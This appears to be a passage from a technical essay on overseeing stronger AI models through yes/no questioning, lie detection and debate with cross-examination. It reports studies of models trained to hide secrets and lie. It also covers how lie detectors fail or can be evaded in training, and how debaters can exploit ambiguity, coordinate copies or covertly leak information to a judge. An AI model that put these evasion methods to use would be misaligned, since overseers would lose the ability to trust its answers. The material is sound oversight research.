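The answerer's mistakes weren't the cause, since it agreed with human labels on 94.0% of 795 answers and confused "yes" with "no" in only 1.1%. The stronger questioner's advantage also didn't come mainly from knowing more. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 2.54 points higher than the weaker GPT-OSS-120B on a subset of 100 papers, and still 2.28 points higher on the 24 papers for which both models could list the right idea before the game.

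The weaker models did worse mainly because they didn't come up with good questions. In a further experiment, four models each proposed a question in every round and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds the average score was between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose, and the weaker models scored more than a point higher than they had alone. The weaker models didn't simply defer to GPT-5.4. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, chose GPT-5.4's question in 34% of rounds and its own in 30%. An overseer might likewise do better by collecting questions from several people or models than by asking more of her own.

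### Ten questions from a weaker model to a stronger one

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the situation of an overseer who understands less than the model she questions. Haiku, a small model, first attempts a problem in mathematics, science or programming. It then asks Opus, a larger model from the same family, ten yes/no questions about its solution and revises the solution using the answers. Because Opus sends only these answers, Haiku receives at most ten bits.

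On problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, the revised solution was correct in 23% to 72% of cases on the easier benchmarks and in 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But Haiku might have found some of its mistakes just by writing the questions, so Rinberg and colleagues also tested a version in which Haiku answered its own questions and a third in which Opus both wrote and answered them. The table gives the percentage of problems that Haiku then solved.

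| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku asks and answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

Haiku makes most of the improvement without Opus. The 72% comes from only 12 problems in number theory, and Haiku recovered 66.7% of those by questioning itself. In 31% of the successful revisions, Opus had answered "yes" to every question, so Haiku corrected its solution without any answer pointing to an error. When Opus did help, it often did so by answering "no" to one question about a specific misunderstanding.

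In some failures, Haiku checked every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, and Opus truthfully confirmed each one. On programming problems, Haiku often asked about type hints and other details that had nothing to do with the bug. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small, inconsistent gains. Letting Opus write the yes/no questions helped more on programming and expert questions, but it also gives the model control over which topics the overseer never asks about.

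Opus had the correct solution while answering, so these figures are for an unusually well-informed model. Rinberg and colleagues warn that when the larger model is wrong, its answers can mislead the smaller one.

### Answerers that lie a limited number of times

None of these answerers had a reason to deceive. The classic model of one that does is the Rényi–Ulam game, in which the answerer may lie up to a fixed number of times. Bshouty notes that the game is equivalent to a problem about membership queries, which can be pictured with a lamp controlled by one of n switches. The questioner may set all the switches as she likes and look at the lamp. A lie means that the lamp shows the wrong state.

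With one permitted lie, the counting condition for N items and q questions is N(q + 1) ≤ 2^q, which raised the number of questions for a million phrases from 20 to 25. If the answerer may lie k times, the questioner has to allow for every choice of up to k false answers among q, and the condition becomes

N × (1 + q + C(q, 2) + … + C(q, k)) ≤ 2^q,

where C(q, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of q. For a million items this requires at least 29 questions with two lies and 33 with three.

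The method fails when the number of lies can grow with the number of questions. Suppose a model may lie in up to a third of its q answers. Take any three phrases on the list. A yes/no question separates at most one of them from the other two, and the model gives the answer that fits those two, so each answer is false for at most one of the three phrases. If one phrase reaches the limit of q/3 false answers, the model drops that phrase and divides any further false answers between the other two. Those two can have 2q/3 false answers between them, which is enough to cover the remaining questions. At least two phrases are therefore still possible after the last question, however large q is and however well the overseer chooses the questions.

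Frequent lies are harmless if the overseer can predict them. If she knows that a model always lies, she can reverse every answer and learn as much as she would from a model that never lies. In the formula for information gain, an answer becomes worthless when ε is one half. As noted earlier, unlimited lying is at least as damaging.

### What outside checks restore

It helps if the overseer can test some of the answers. If they all point to one phrase, she can type it in. If the safeguards drop, she has found the trigger, whether or not the answers were honest. If the safeguards hold, she knows that the model lied at least once, but she has ruled out only that phrase. Testing the final phrase therefore protects her from accepting a false trigger, but a model that keeps lying can still force her to test every phrase on the list.

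Checks on individual answers can restore a limit on the number of lies. Suppose checking takes a lot of effort, so an overseer checks each answer with probability one half, without the model knowing which. A model that lies seven times escapes detection with probability 1/128, less than 1%. If she finds no lies, she can reasonably plan for at most six, and for a million phrases the counting condition then requires at least 43 questions. If she finds a lie, she knows not to trust the other answers.

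These checks need a source of truth that doesn't depend on the model being questioned. It could be a trial, a record, a calculation, or a second model rewarded for exposing the first one's false answers, as in debate. An overseer may have none of these for a question such as "Do you have a hidden goal?"

### A fixed list of unrelated questions

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use a model's answers without assuming they are true. The paper counts a false statement as a lie if the model gives the right answer to the same question under an ordinary prompt. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked directly, "Did you just lie?", and it stood by its lies in more than 80% of cases when asked other follow-up questions.

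After a suspected lie, the researchers asked the model 48 fixed yes/no questions unrelated to it, each in a fresh copy of the conversation so that the answers wouldn't influence one another. Twenty-four questions were about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The remaining fourteen had no clear answer, including one that asked the model to pick randomly between yes and no.

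A simple classifier, logistic regression, turns the answers into a probability of a lie. With aᵢ equal to 1 if the answer to question i is "yes" and 0 if it is "no",

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁a₁ + … + w₄₈a₄₈)).

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers by instructing GPT-3.5 to lie or be truthful, and fitted the weights w to 70% of them. A yes/no answer can be false and still help detect a lie, as long as models tend to answer differently after lying.

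They then applied the detector, with its weights unchanged, to other models and other kinds of lies. The results below are AUC values. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Lies tested | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, instructed to lie on new topics | above 0.99 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
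| GPT-3, four versions trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5, lying to reach a goal, such as making a sale | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The transfer to models with a different architecture surprised Pacchiardi and colleagues, and they couldn't fully explain it. The results were weakest for lies that the models hadn't been told to tell, which would worry an overseer most. The factual questions were little better than chance at detecting goal-directed lies (AUC 0.53), because a model that lies to sell a dog has no reason to answer unrelated questions wrongly, such as one about Venezuela.

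The detector performed better when it used the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of the answer itself. For agreement with a wrong suggestion, the AUC rose from 0.42 to 0.74. This difference provides more information than a yes or no, and it isn't available to someone who sees only the text of the answers.

The detector seems to respond more to a model's readiness to lie than to the lie itself. Its scores closely followed the probability that the model would lie in its next answers, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. It gave false alarms for models that had been told to lie but hadn't lied yet, and it missed lies when the model was then told to be truthful for the rest of the conversation. It would probably struggle with a model that is honest about everything except one secret. Pacchiardi and colleagues did detect lies well when they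 told GPT-3.5 to lie about only one topic (AUC 0.98), but they did not test a model that had learned by itself to keep a secret.

### Models trained to conceal something

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested the method on such secrets. They report that it had already performed close to chance in many settings on an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench (2025). But a bad result might also mean that the supposed liars weren't lying, since a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial or may repeat it as a reflex.

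They therefore trained 13 models to keep a secret and looked for evidence that the models acted on it. Some, for example, learned to assume that the user was a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, such a model said it had no information, but it used feminine forms when the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about her trip to the bakery. Other models gave wrong answers to mathematics problems posed in English, invented citations or promoted themselves. All of them mentioned the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers.

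For these tests, Cooney and colleagues used 50 unrelated questions with log-probabilities and trained a new classifier for each model. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged.

The method still worked on lies told under instruction, and across 31 models it tended to work better on the more capable ones. The median balanced accuracy was 0.85 for the models from which the secret-keepers were made, but 0.50, which is chance, for the secret-keepers. The AUC fell less, from 0.93 to 0.62, so the scores still contained a little information that the threshold did not capture. An overseer can't easily find a better threshold, because she would need a collection of the model's known lies.

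When Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models the gender secret as an instruction, the unrelated questions also did little better than chance, so training isn't the whole explanation. The method apparently detects lying when a model gives wrong answers to trivia questions, but not when it hides a single fact.

The newer detectors return to the direct question but ignore the model's answer. Cooney and colleagues ask "did you lie in the last message?" and apply a classifier, called a probe, to the model's internal activations at the point where it answers yes or no. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the secret-keepers, compared with 0.81 on instructed lies. A model that read the secret-keepers' written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. They conclude that current detectors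 cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) supplies the model's answer as well, appending the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the conversation before applying a probe. Because the answer is always the same, it carries no information, and the detector can learn only from the activations. For Llama models, this made no difference on one dataset, helped slightly on a second and helped a great deal on a third. For Qwen models, it made detection worse. An overseer who can only exchange text with the model can't use either kind of probe.

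Choosing the question is also hard. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on models with seven different hidden goals and needs questions to which "no" is a lie from one model but honest from another. A question such as "Do you have any undisclosed triggers?" doesn't qualify, because "no" would be a lie from every model. The paper discarded 153 of its 700 questions because they were too general, touched on a second goal or were otherwise impossible to judge. But a specific question helps an overseer only if she has already guessed the secret. The translation into French revealed a belief that the model denied, but only someone who suspected a belief about gender would have thought to check the verb endings.

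A detector that scores statements also has nothing to score if the model says nothing. Anthropic points out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. A direct yes/no question can force an assertion if the overseer insists on an answer and asks about what the model is concealing.

Developers can also try to make the model being questioned more honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, got the best results from training on general examples of honest behaviour and from prompts that encourage honesty. Training a model against a lie detector is riskier. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that this can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the detector. The model became more honest when the detector caught most lies, the training used responses collected beforehand, and a strong penalty kept the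 model close to its original behaviour. The unrelated questions tested by Cooney and colleagues detected hidden goals no better than chance, so they don't meet the first condition.

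## Debate and cross-examination with a limited judge

An overseer who can't check a model's answers herself can reward a second model for exposing the false ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way for tasks whose results people can't judge directly.

### The rules

A debate has two models, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
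2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the debate and names the winner.

The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debate is only for training the models, so once they are trained, the overseer can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because she may have been sure about Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost,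 since Bali was still a good enough reply to her first suggestion, Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument and can be short, even if a full account of the question would be enormous.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. One reason to believe the claim is that a liar has to defend every statement, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. They also warn against rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because the two could then collude on lies that fit together.

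### Each move supplies a quantifier

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which outputs "yes" or "no", to find out what a limited judge could decide. Alice wins on "yes" and Bob wins on "no". The debaters have unlimited computing power, but their statements must be short enough for H to read.

If only Alice makes a statement x, she can win exactly when there is an x that the judge H accepts. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice needs an x that H accepts for every y. Alice's move therefore corresponds to the quantifier "there is", and Bob's to "for all".

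| Statements | Alice can win exactly when | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| Alice's x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice's x, then Bob's y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, in turn | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

Σ₂P is the counterpart of Σ₂, described earlier, with quantifiers that range only over short strings. The holiday question has this form if the judge can compare any two destinations: there is a destination that no other beats. A judge working alone needs 999 comparisons to choose among a thousand destinations, but with two perfect debaters she needs only one, between Alice's choice and the strongest rival Bob can find.

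If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate decides every problem in PSPACE. It can't decide more, because an algorithm can determine the winner by searching all possible debates while keeping only one in memory at a time. The mathematics predates the debate proposal, as Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, cite a 1981 result that characterises PSPACE by two-player games of polynomial length in which both players see everything.

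A second debater can matter when the judge relies on a black box, such as a person's judgment. Without a black box, a single model with unlimited computing power can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any true PSPACE claim. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem behind this result fails when the judge relies on one. The argument for debate still works, because it only needs the judge to give a verdict at the end.

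A short debate can check a long computation, such as counting primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2^20. Suppose Alice claims 82,026. She must state how many lie in each half of the range. If her two numbers add up to her total, at least one is false, and Bob picks that half. They keep halving the range this way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If Alice had told the truth, she could have defended whichever half Bob chose.

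For primes below 2^200, the judge would need only 200 rounds. But the debaters have to know the right counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^100 steps.

### A debate about a recurring value

The following game doesn't come from the debate literature, but it applies the same idea to the one-error theorem. The questioner in that theorem needed to know whether a value r appears infinitely often in a function F, and existential questions couldn't settle this. The question has two quantifier blocks:

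∀b ∃x (x > b and F(x) = r).

It becomes a debate with two moves. The denier, who claims that r eventually stops appearing, names a bound b. The affirmer then names a position x beyond b. The judge looks up F(x), and the affirmer wins if the value is r.

The function h from that section equals 5 at every odd input from 3 onwards. If the denier names 1,000,000, the affirmer names 1,000,001 and wins. If h instead equalled 5 at only a billion inputs, the denier would name the last of them and win. The judge checks only one value of h, which is a question without quantifiers, but if both sides play perfectly, the outcome gives the right answer to a question with two blocks of quantifiers.

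An affirmer who is right can always find a move by checking the positions after b one by one, but a denier who is right has to name a position after which r never appears. No algorithm that can only look up values of F can always find such a position. If one existed, the questioner could run it herself to get b, ask the existential question "Does r appear after b?", and learn whether r recurs. She could then repair the faulty program, which the theorem rules out.

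A denier who names too small a bound loses even though r eventually stops, so the judge wrongly concludes that r recurs. A second try with a larger bound doesn't solve the problem, because if the denier loses again, a still larger bound might have worked.

### Perfect play and a reliable judge

In a finite debate, a search can in principle find perfect play, but it may take exponential time. Without perfect play, the record of a debate is only evidence. The record of the prime debate covers only one path through the halvings, so Alice's victory doesn't prove that her total is right. Her victory is good evidence only if Bob would have found a false half if there had been one.

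*AI safety via debate* and its successors describe what is true when both sides play optimally. According to *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), debate reaches PSPACE in the sense that a judge who knew the model was optimal could trust its answer, even if she couldn't verify it. A reader of that post objects that physical machines probably can't solve problems outside P. If so, and if P and PSPACE differ, nobody can build models that play every such debate perfectly, and proofs about perfect play don't establish that the models people do build are safe. Another reader replies that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum. Both points seem right, because a method that failed even under perfect play would be hard to recommend, but a method that succeeded there might still fail with the models people can build.

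The debaters also have to be well matched. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. Irving and colleagues would use the same network for both debaters, which makes them equally able. But it also gives them the same false beliefs, so neither will expose those errors.

The judge may also be the weak point. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or training people to judge better. They also imagine debaters narrowing a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long to whether one statement follows from three others that both accept. A judge might be able to decide this without knowing what the technical terms mean, but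 Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether people can do so reliably.

Finally, training might not lead to honest play even if honest play is best. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a model that has gone back to lying. Their small experiment with images of handwritten digits was too simple to settle these questions.

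### The trick that defeated debate between people

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI used human debaters to look for weaknesses in debate (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one. A typical question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer in more than 90% of debates within ten minutes.

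In early free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. Even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable.

The team therefore imposed a stricter structure. Each debater supported a position with two to four short claims, and the opponent raised objections. Each following round dealt with one disputed objection, until the judge had only a narrow claim to consider. To make the test demanding, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

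This structure revealed that debaters could exploit ambiguity. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. X might have one reading that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. The debater then adopts the first reading if the opponent disputes X, and the second if the opponent disputes the implication.

In one debate, the dishonest side claimed that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but none spills because the escaped air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but they don't displace more.

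One question about the word "iceberg" could settle this case. But a complicated concept may have more possible readings than the debaters can rule out in the text the judge has time to read, and the rules limited each argument to 250 characters. The judge also can't rule against every ambiguous debater, because the honest one will sometimes be ambiguous too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater puts the question to a copy of the opponent from when it made the claim, before it knew which part would be attacked. The debater may ask several times, perhaps ten, and choose one answer to quote to the judge.

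If the copy replies that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy replies that the term includes the air as well, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If copies give conflicting replies, the judge can see the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues were less sure about evasive replies. They hoped an honest debater could rephrase the question and show the judge the evasions, but thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still succeed.

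Since nobody can copy a person, the team used substitutes. Under one rule, a debater who received an unexpected answer could return the debate to the earlier round. The opponent then committed to an answer, and the debate continued from there. This works only if both sides act in good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise keep sending the debate back. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but this is much weaker evidence than a success rate above their 90% target would have been.

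Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest running several copies of the model, or querying the same one without the earlier messages of the debate.

### Why consistent copies extend the reach to NEXP

In an ordinary debate, everything the debaters rely on has to fit into the transcript. They can argue about a very long computation by halving it, as they did with the primes, but Alice has to state the full contents of the computer's memory at the midpoint. If the memory is too large to write down, she can only describe it roughly. Her description may fit the first half of the computation on one reading and the second half on another, so Bob can't tell which half to attack. The ambiguous iceberg caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

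Cross-examination lets Bob hold Alice to an answer far too large to write down. Barnes and colleagues make the argument with computations, but an exam timetable is a simpler example. Suppose a university has 2^200 exams, and a short program can check whether any given pair shares a student. Alice claims that the exams fit into three time slots with no student having two exams at once.

Bob asks one copy of Alice for the time slot of one exam and another copy for the slot of a second. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so each answer can depend only on the exam that copy was asked about. The answers the copies would give for every exam therefore form a complete timetable, even though nobody writes it out. If no valid timetable exists, this one must contain a clash. Bob asks about the two clashing exams and shows the judge the answers. The judge only has to confirm that the exams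 share a student and that the two slots are the same.

If Alice's copies answered at random, they would contradict one another. When ten copies each pick one of the three slots at random for the same exam, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 19,683. An honest Alice's copies must also all describe the same timetable, such as the first in alphabetical order, because there may be many valid ones.

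Alice's claim still has a single "there is" quantifier, but the object she claims exists may now be exponentially large. Every problem in NEXP translates into a timetable question like this one, so cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can decide in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect it to be strictly larger, though nobody has proved this.

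This result depends on perfect play even more than the PSPACE result does, because Bob has to find a clash among 2^200 exams. A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument contains an error but be unable to find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use "cross-examination" for a different arrangement, in which Alice writes out a whole computation that is too long for the judge to read. Bob points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. Because Alice can write the whole computation down, the judge doesn't need to reconstruct it from the answers of separate copies.

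### Copies that share memory or coordinate

The timetable argument fails if the copies can see one another's questions. Four exams can't fit into three slots if every two of them share a student. If the copies are independent, each exam has a fixed slot and two exams must have the same one, so Bob asks about those two. But if the second copy can see the first question and its answer, it names a different slot, and any pair Bob picks looks fine. He could still catch Alice by asking about all four exams. But with 2^200 exams, the contradiction may appear only after more answers than he could ever collect.

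Cross-examination can also fail if Alice's copies share a secret, even if no copy sees another's question. Suppose they agree at random on one of many faulty timetables. Their answers are consistent with each other, but Bob doesn't know which timetable they chose, so he doesn't know where to look for the clash in it. Barnes and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, so that Bob knows how Alice's copies would answer.

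A dishonest Alice then has an incentive to be unpredictable to Bob but predictable to her own copies, even though Bob is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and a team loses if its members make different moves. If a team always plays rock, its opponents can predict this and play paper. If its members choose at random, their moves differ two times out of three, and they lose. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the debate game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never converge.

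Independence also matters when the copies supply random numbers. Irving and colleagues had noted that in a debate about a process with random steps, a dishonest Alice could choose outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely together. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a copy of each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 for every step, and the protocol adds the two and drops any whole part. The result is uniformly random if at least one of the numbers is uniformly random and the other copy chose its number without seeing it. A copy that saw the other number first could produce any result it wanted.

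### Information beyond the verdict

In this protocol, Alice also reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Bob can challenge a report that is too far off, but the protocol tolerates small errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that this tolerance lets Alice pass on information that the judge never asked for. She can shift her reports slightly up or down depending on some unrelated yes/no fact, with little effect on her chance of winning. A single report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until the judge has enough information to determine the fact.

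The judge wanted one bit and may get the right one, but also receives other information that Alice selected, which could influence later decisions. Holland and colleagues reduce Alice's freedom to choose this information by having Bob also look for small errors that persist over several rounds, although this gives the judge more work. This limits the strategy they studied, but Alice may have other ways to convey information through a debate that she wins honestly.

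## How few bits of a debate a judge must read

A debate can be far longer than a judge has time to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out the minimum number of bits she must read to decide a question correctly, which they call debate query complexity.

### What counts as a read

Alice and Bob debate the value of a function f, which maps each n-bit input x to 0 or 1. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1. They take turns writing bits, for a number of turns fixed in advance. The judge then reads single bits of x and of the transcript, choosing each one based on what she has already read, and names the winner. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which there is a debate where the judge reads at most ℓ bits and the debater who is right can always win, whatever the input and whatever the opponent writes.

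The count includes every bit the judge reads, from either the input or the transcript. It excludes the length of the debate and the debaters' work. If Alice writes a billion bits and the judge reads 30, the count is 30.

The published definition mistakenly describes the debaters as not knowing x in one place, while in a later passage both of them see it. The protocols work only if both see x, because Alice has to compute with it and Bob has to find her errors.

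### Pointing to one wrong gate

Suppose Alice, Bob and the judge all know a circuit for f, with numbered gates that each have two inputs. The main protocol has four steps.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate for the input x.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate. He can pick a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if Alice wrote 1 there.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's value for that gate, then the values of its two inputs. Each of these inputs is either another gate on Alice's list or a bit of x.
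4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he picked the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

A gate number takes log₂(size) bits, rounded up, where the size is the number of gates. So

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3.

One example is the parity of 1,024 bits, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Gates 1 to 512 combine the input bits in pairs, gates 513 to 768 combine those results in pairs, and so on, until gate 1,023 outputs the parity. A gate number takes 10 bits, so the judge reads 13 bits in all. Without the debaters, she would have to read all 1,024 input bits, since any bit she skipped could change the answer.

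Suppose the number of 1s is odd, so that Alice is wrong. Bob has a winning reply to anything she writes:

- Alice gives the true value of every gate, including 1 for gate 1,023. Bob picks gate 1,023, and the judge sees the 1.
- Alice changes only gate 1,023, to 0. Its inputs, gates 1,021 and 1,022, have different values, so the output should be 1. Bob picks gate 1,023 again.
- Alice hides the lie at the bottom. The first two input bits are 1 and 0, but she writes 0 for gate 1 and computes everything else correctly from this false value. Every later gate follows from its inputs, and gate 1,023 comes out as 0. Bob picks gate 1, and the judge checks it against the two input bits.
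- Alice scatters errors over many gates. Bob needs only one of them.

She has no other way out, because if every value followed from its inputs, gate 1,023 would have to be 1.

Now suppose the number of 1s is even. If Alice has written every value correctly, any gate Bob picks will pass the check, and he loses. But if she has made a single mistake, Bob can point to it and win, even though her conclusion is right. An honest Alice therefore has to get all 1,023 gates right. Her list also has to be final before Bob points. Otherwise she could fix the disputed gate by moving the error to another one.

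This protocol works for any gates with two inputs, not only the AND and OR gates that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, because the judge only compares three values with the gate's truth table. The choice of gates affects the circuit's size. C. P. Schnorr proved that computing the parity of n bits takes at least 3(n − 1) gates without XOR, and *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) turns his proof into an efficient algorithm that, given any smaller circuit, finds an input on which it fails. For 1,024 bits, the minimum is 3,069 gates if negations aren't counted. A gate number then takes 12 bits, so with the three values the judge reads 15 bits.

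### Walking down the circuit

A second protocol needs a much shorter transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt it from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuit depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

Suppose the circuit has only AND and OR gates, with any negations applied directly to the input bits. The debaters start at the output gate and repeatedly move to one of the current gate's inputs until they reach an input bit. Alice chooses the move at AND gates, and Bob chooses at OR gates. Alice wins if they end at a 0, and Bob wins if they end at a 1.

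If the output is 0, Alice can keep the walk on gates with the value 0. An AND gate with the value 0 has at least one input that is 0, and she moves there. An OR gate with the value 0 has only 0s as inputs, so Bob has no way to leave. If the output is 1, Bob can keep the walk on 1s in the same way. The judge reads one bit per step to follow the path and then looks at the input bit, so

DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1.

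Ten layers of AND gates can decide whether all 1,024 bits are 1. Alice gives the position of a 0 in ten bits, and the judge reads those and then the bit at that position, which makes 11 reads, compared with 13 for the gate protocol. The walk is worse for parity, because each XOR takes two layers of AND and OR gates, so the circuit has 20 layers and the judge reads 21 bits.

(The theorem claims the depth bound for gates of any kind, but the proof covers only AND and OR. The value of an XOR gate always depends on both inputs, so moving to one of them doesn't settle the dispute.)

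The walk can save at most two reads over the gate protocol, since a circuit with d layers of two-input gates has at most 2^d − 1 gates that can affect its output. But for a circuit with 1,024 layers and about a million gates, the walk takes 1,025 reads and the gate protocol takes 23. The debaters write only about a thousand bits in the walk, though, compared with a million in the gate protocol.

### Why fewer than log n reads are not enough

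The judge's first read is always at the same position. Her second depends on the first bit she read, so it has at most two possible positions. Her third has at most four, and so on. With ℓ reads, there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions she might read. If an input bit is not among them, its value can't affect which debater can force a win, so f doesn't depend on that bit. So if f depends on all n bits, then 2^ℓ − 1 ≥ n, and therefore ℓ > log₂ n.

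Ten reads allow for only 1,023 possible positions, one too few for the parity of 1,024 bits, so the judge needs at least 11 reads. The gate protocol uses 13, so the minimum is 11, 12 or 13.

Letting the judge choose at random where to read hardly reduces the number of reads needed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if f depends on every bit, a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads. For each position i, they take two inputs that differ only at i and have different answers, then construct one transcript that fits both. In it, Alice argues as she would on the input where she is right, and Bob argues as he would on the input where he is right. The judge therefore has to read bit i to tell the two inputs apart.

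A plan with fewer than log₂ n − 3 reads contains fewer than n/8 positions, so for at least seven-eighths of the pairs it gives the same verdict on both inputs and is wrong about one of them. On an input picked at random from the pairs, the plan errs at least 7/16 of the time, and a random choice between such plans does no better. For 1,024 bits, a randomised judge needs at least seven reads to err less often than this.

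Brown-Cohen and colleagues also bound how many reads a judge can save by using randomness. If a randomised judge can decide a debate with q reads, a deterministic judge needs fewer than q + log₂ N + 10, where N is the total number of bits in the input and transcript.

### Problems without a known small circuit

The gate protocol is efficient only if f has a small circuit, and for many problems, such as 3-SAT, nobody knows one. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so as to make every clause in a list true. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "X₅ is true, or X₉ is false, or X₂₀ is true".

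*A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) uses an encoding that writes 1,023 clauses over 1,023 variables in 33,759 bits. Each clause lists three alternatives, and each alternative takes ten bits for the variable's number and one for true or false. In a debate over whether the clauses are satisfiable, Bob claims that they are and writes a value for every variable. Alice points to a clause that his values violate. The judge reads her ten-bit pointer, the 33 bits of that clause and Bob's values for its three variables, 46 bits in all.

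As the previous section explained, debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE, but the judge might have to read the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce how much she must read by applying the gate protocol to her own verdict. After the original debate, Alice takes a circuit that computes the verdict from the input and the transcript, and writes down the value of each gate. Bob then points to one gate. If the circuit has m gates, the judge needs log₂ m + 3 reads.

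Since m is at most a fixed power of n, such as n³, the number of reads is at most a fixed multiple of log n, written O(log n). Brown-Cohen and colleagues give around 20 reads for a million-bit input, but that figure leaves out the multiple. If computing the verdict takes n³ gates, the number is 63.

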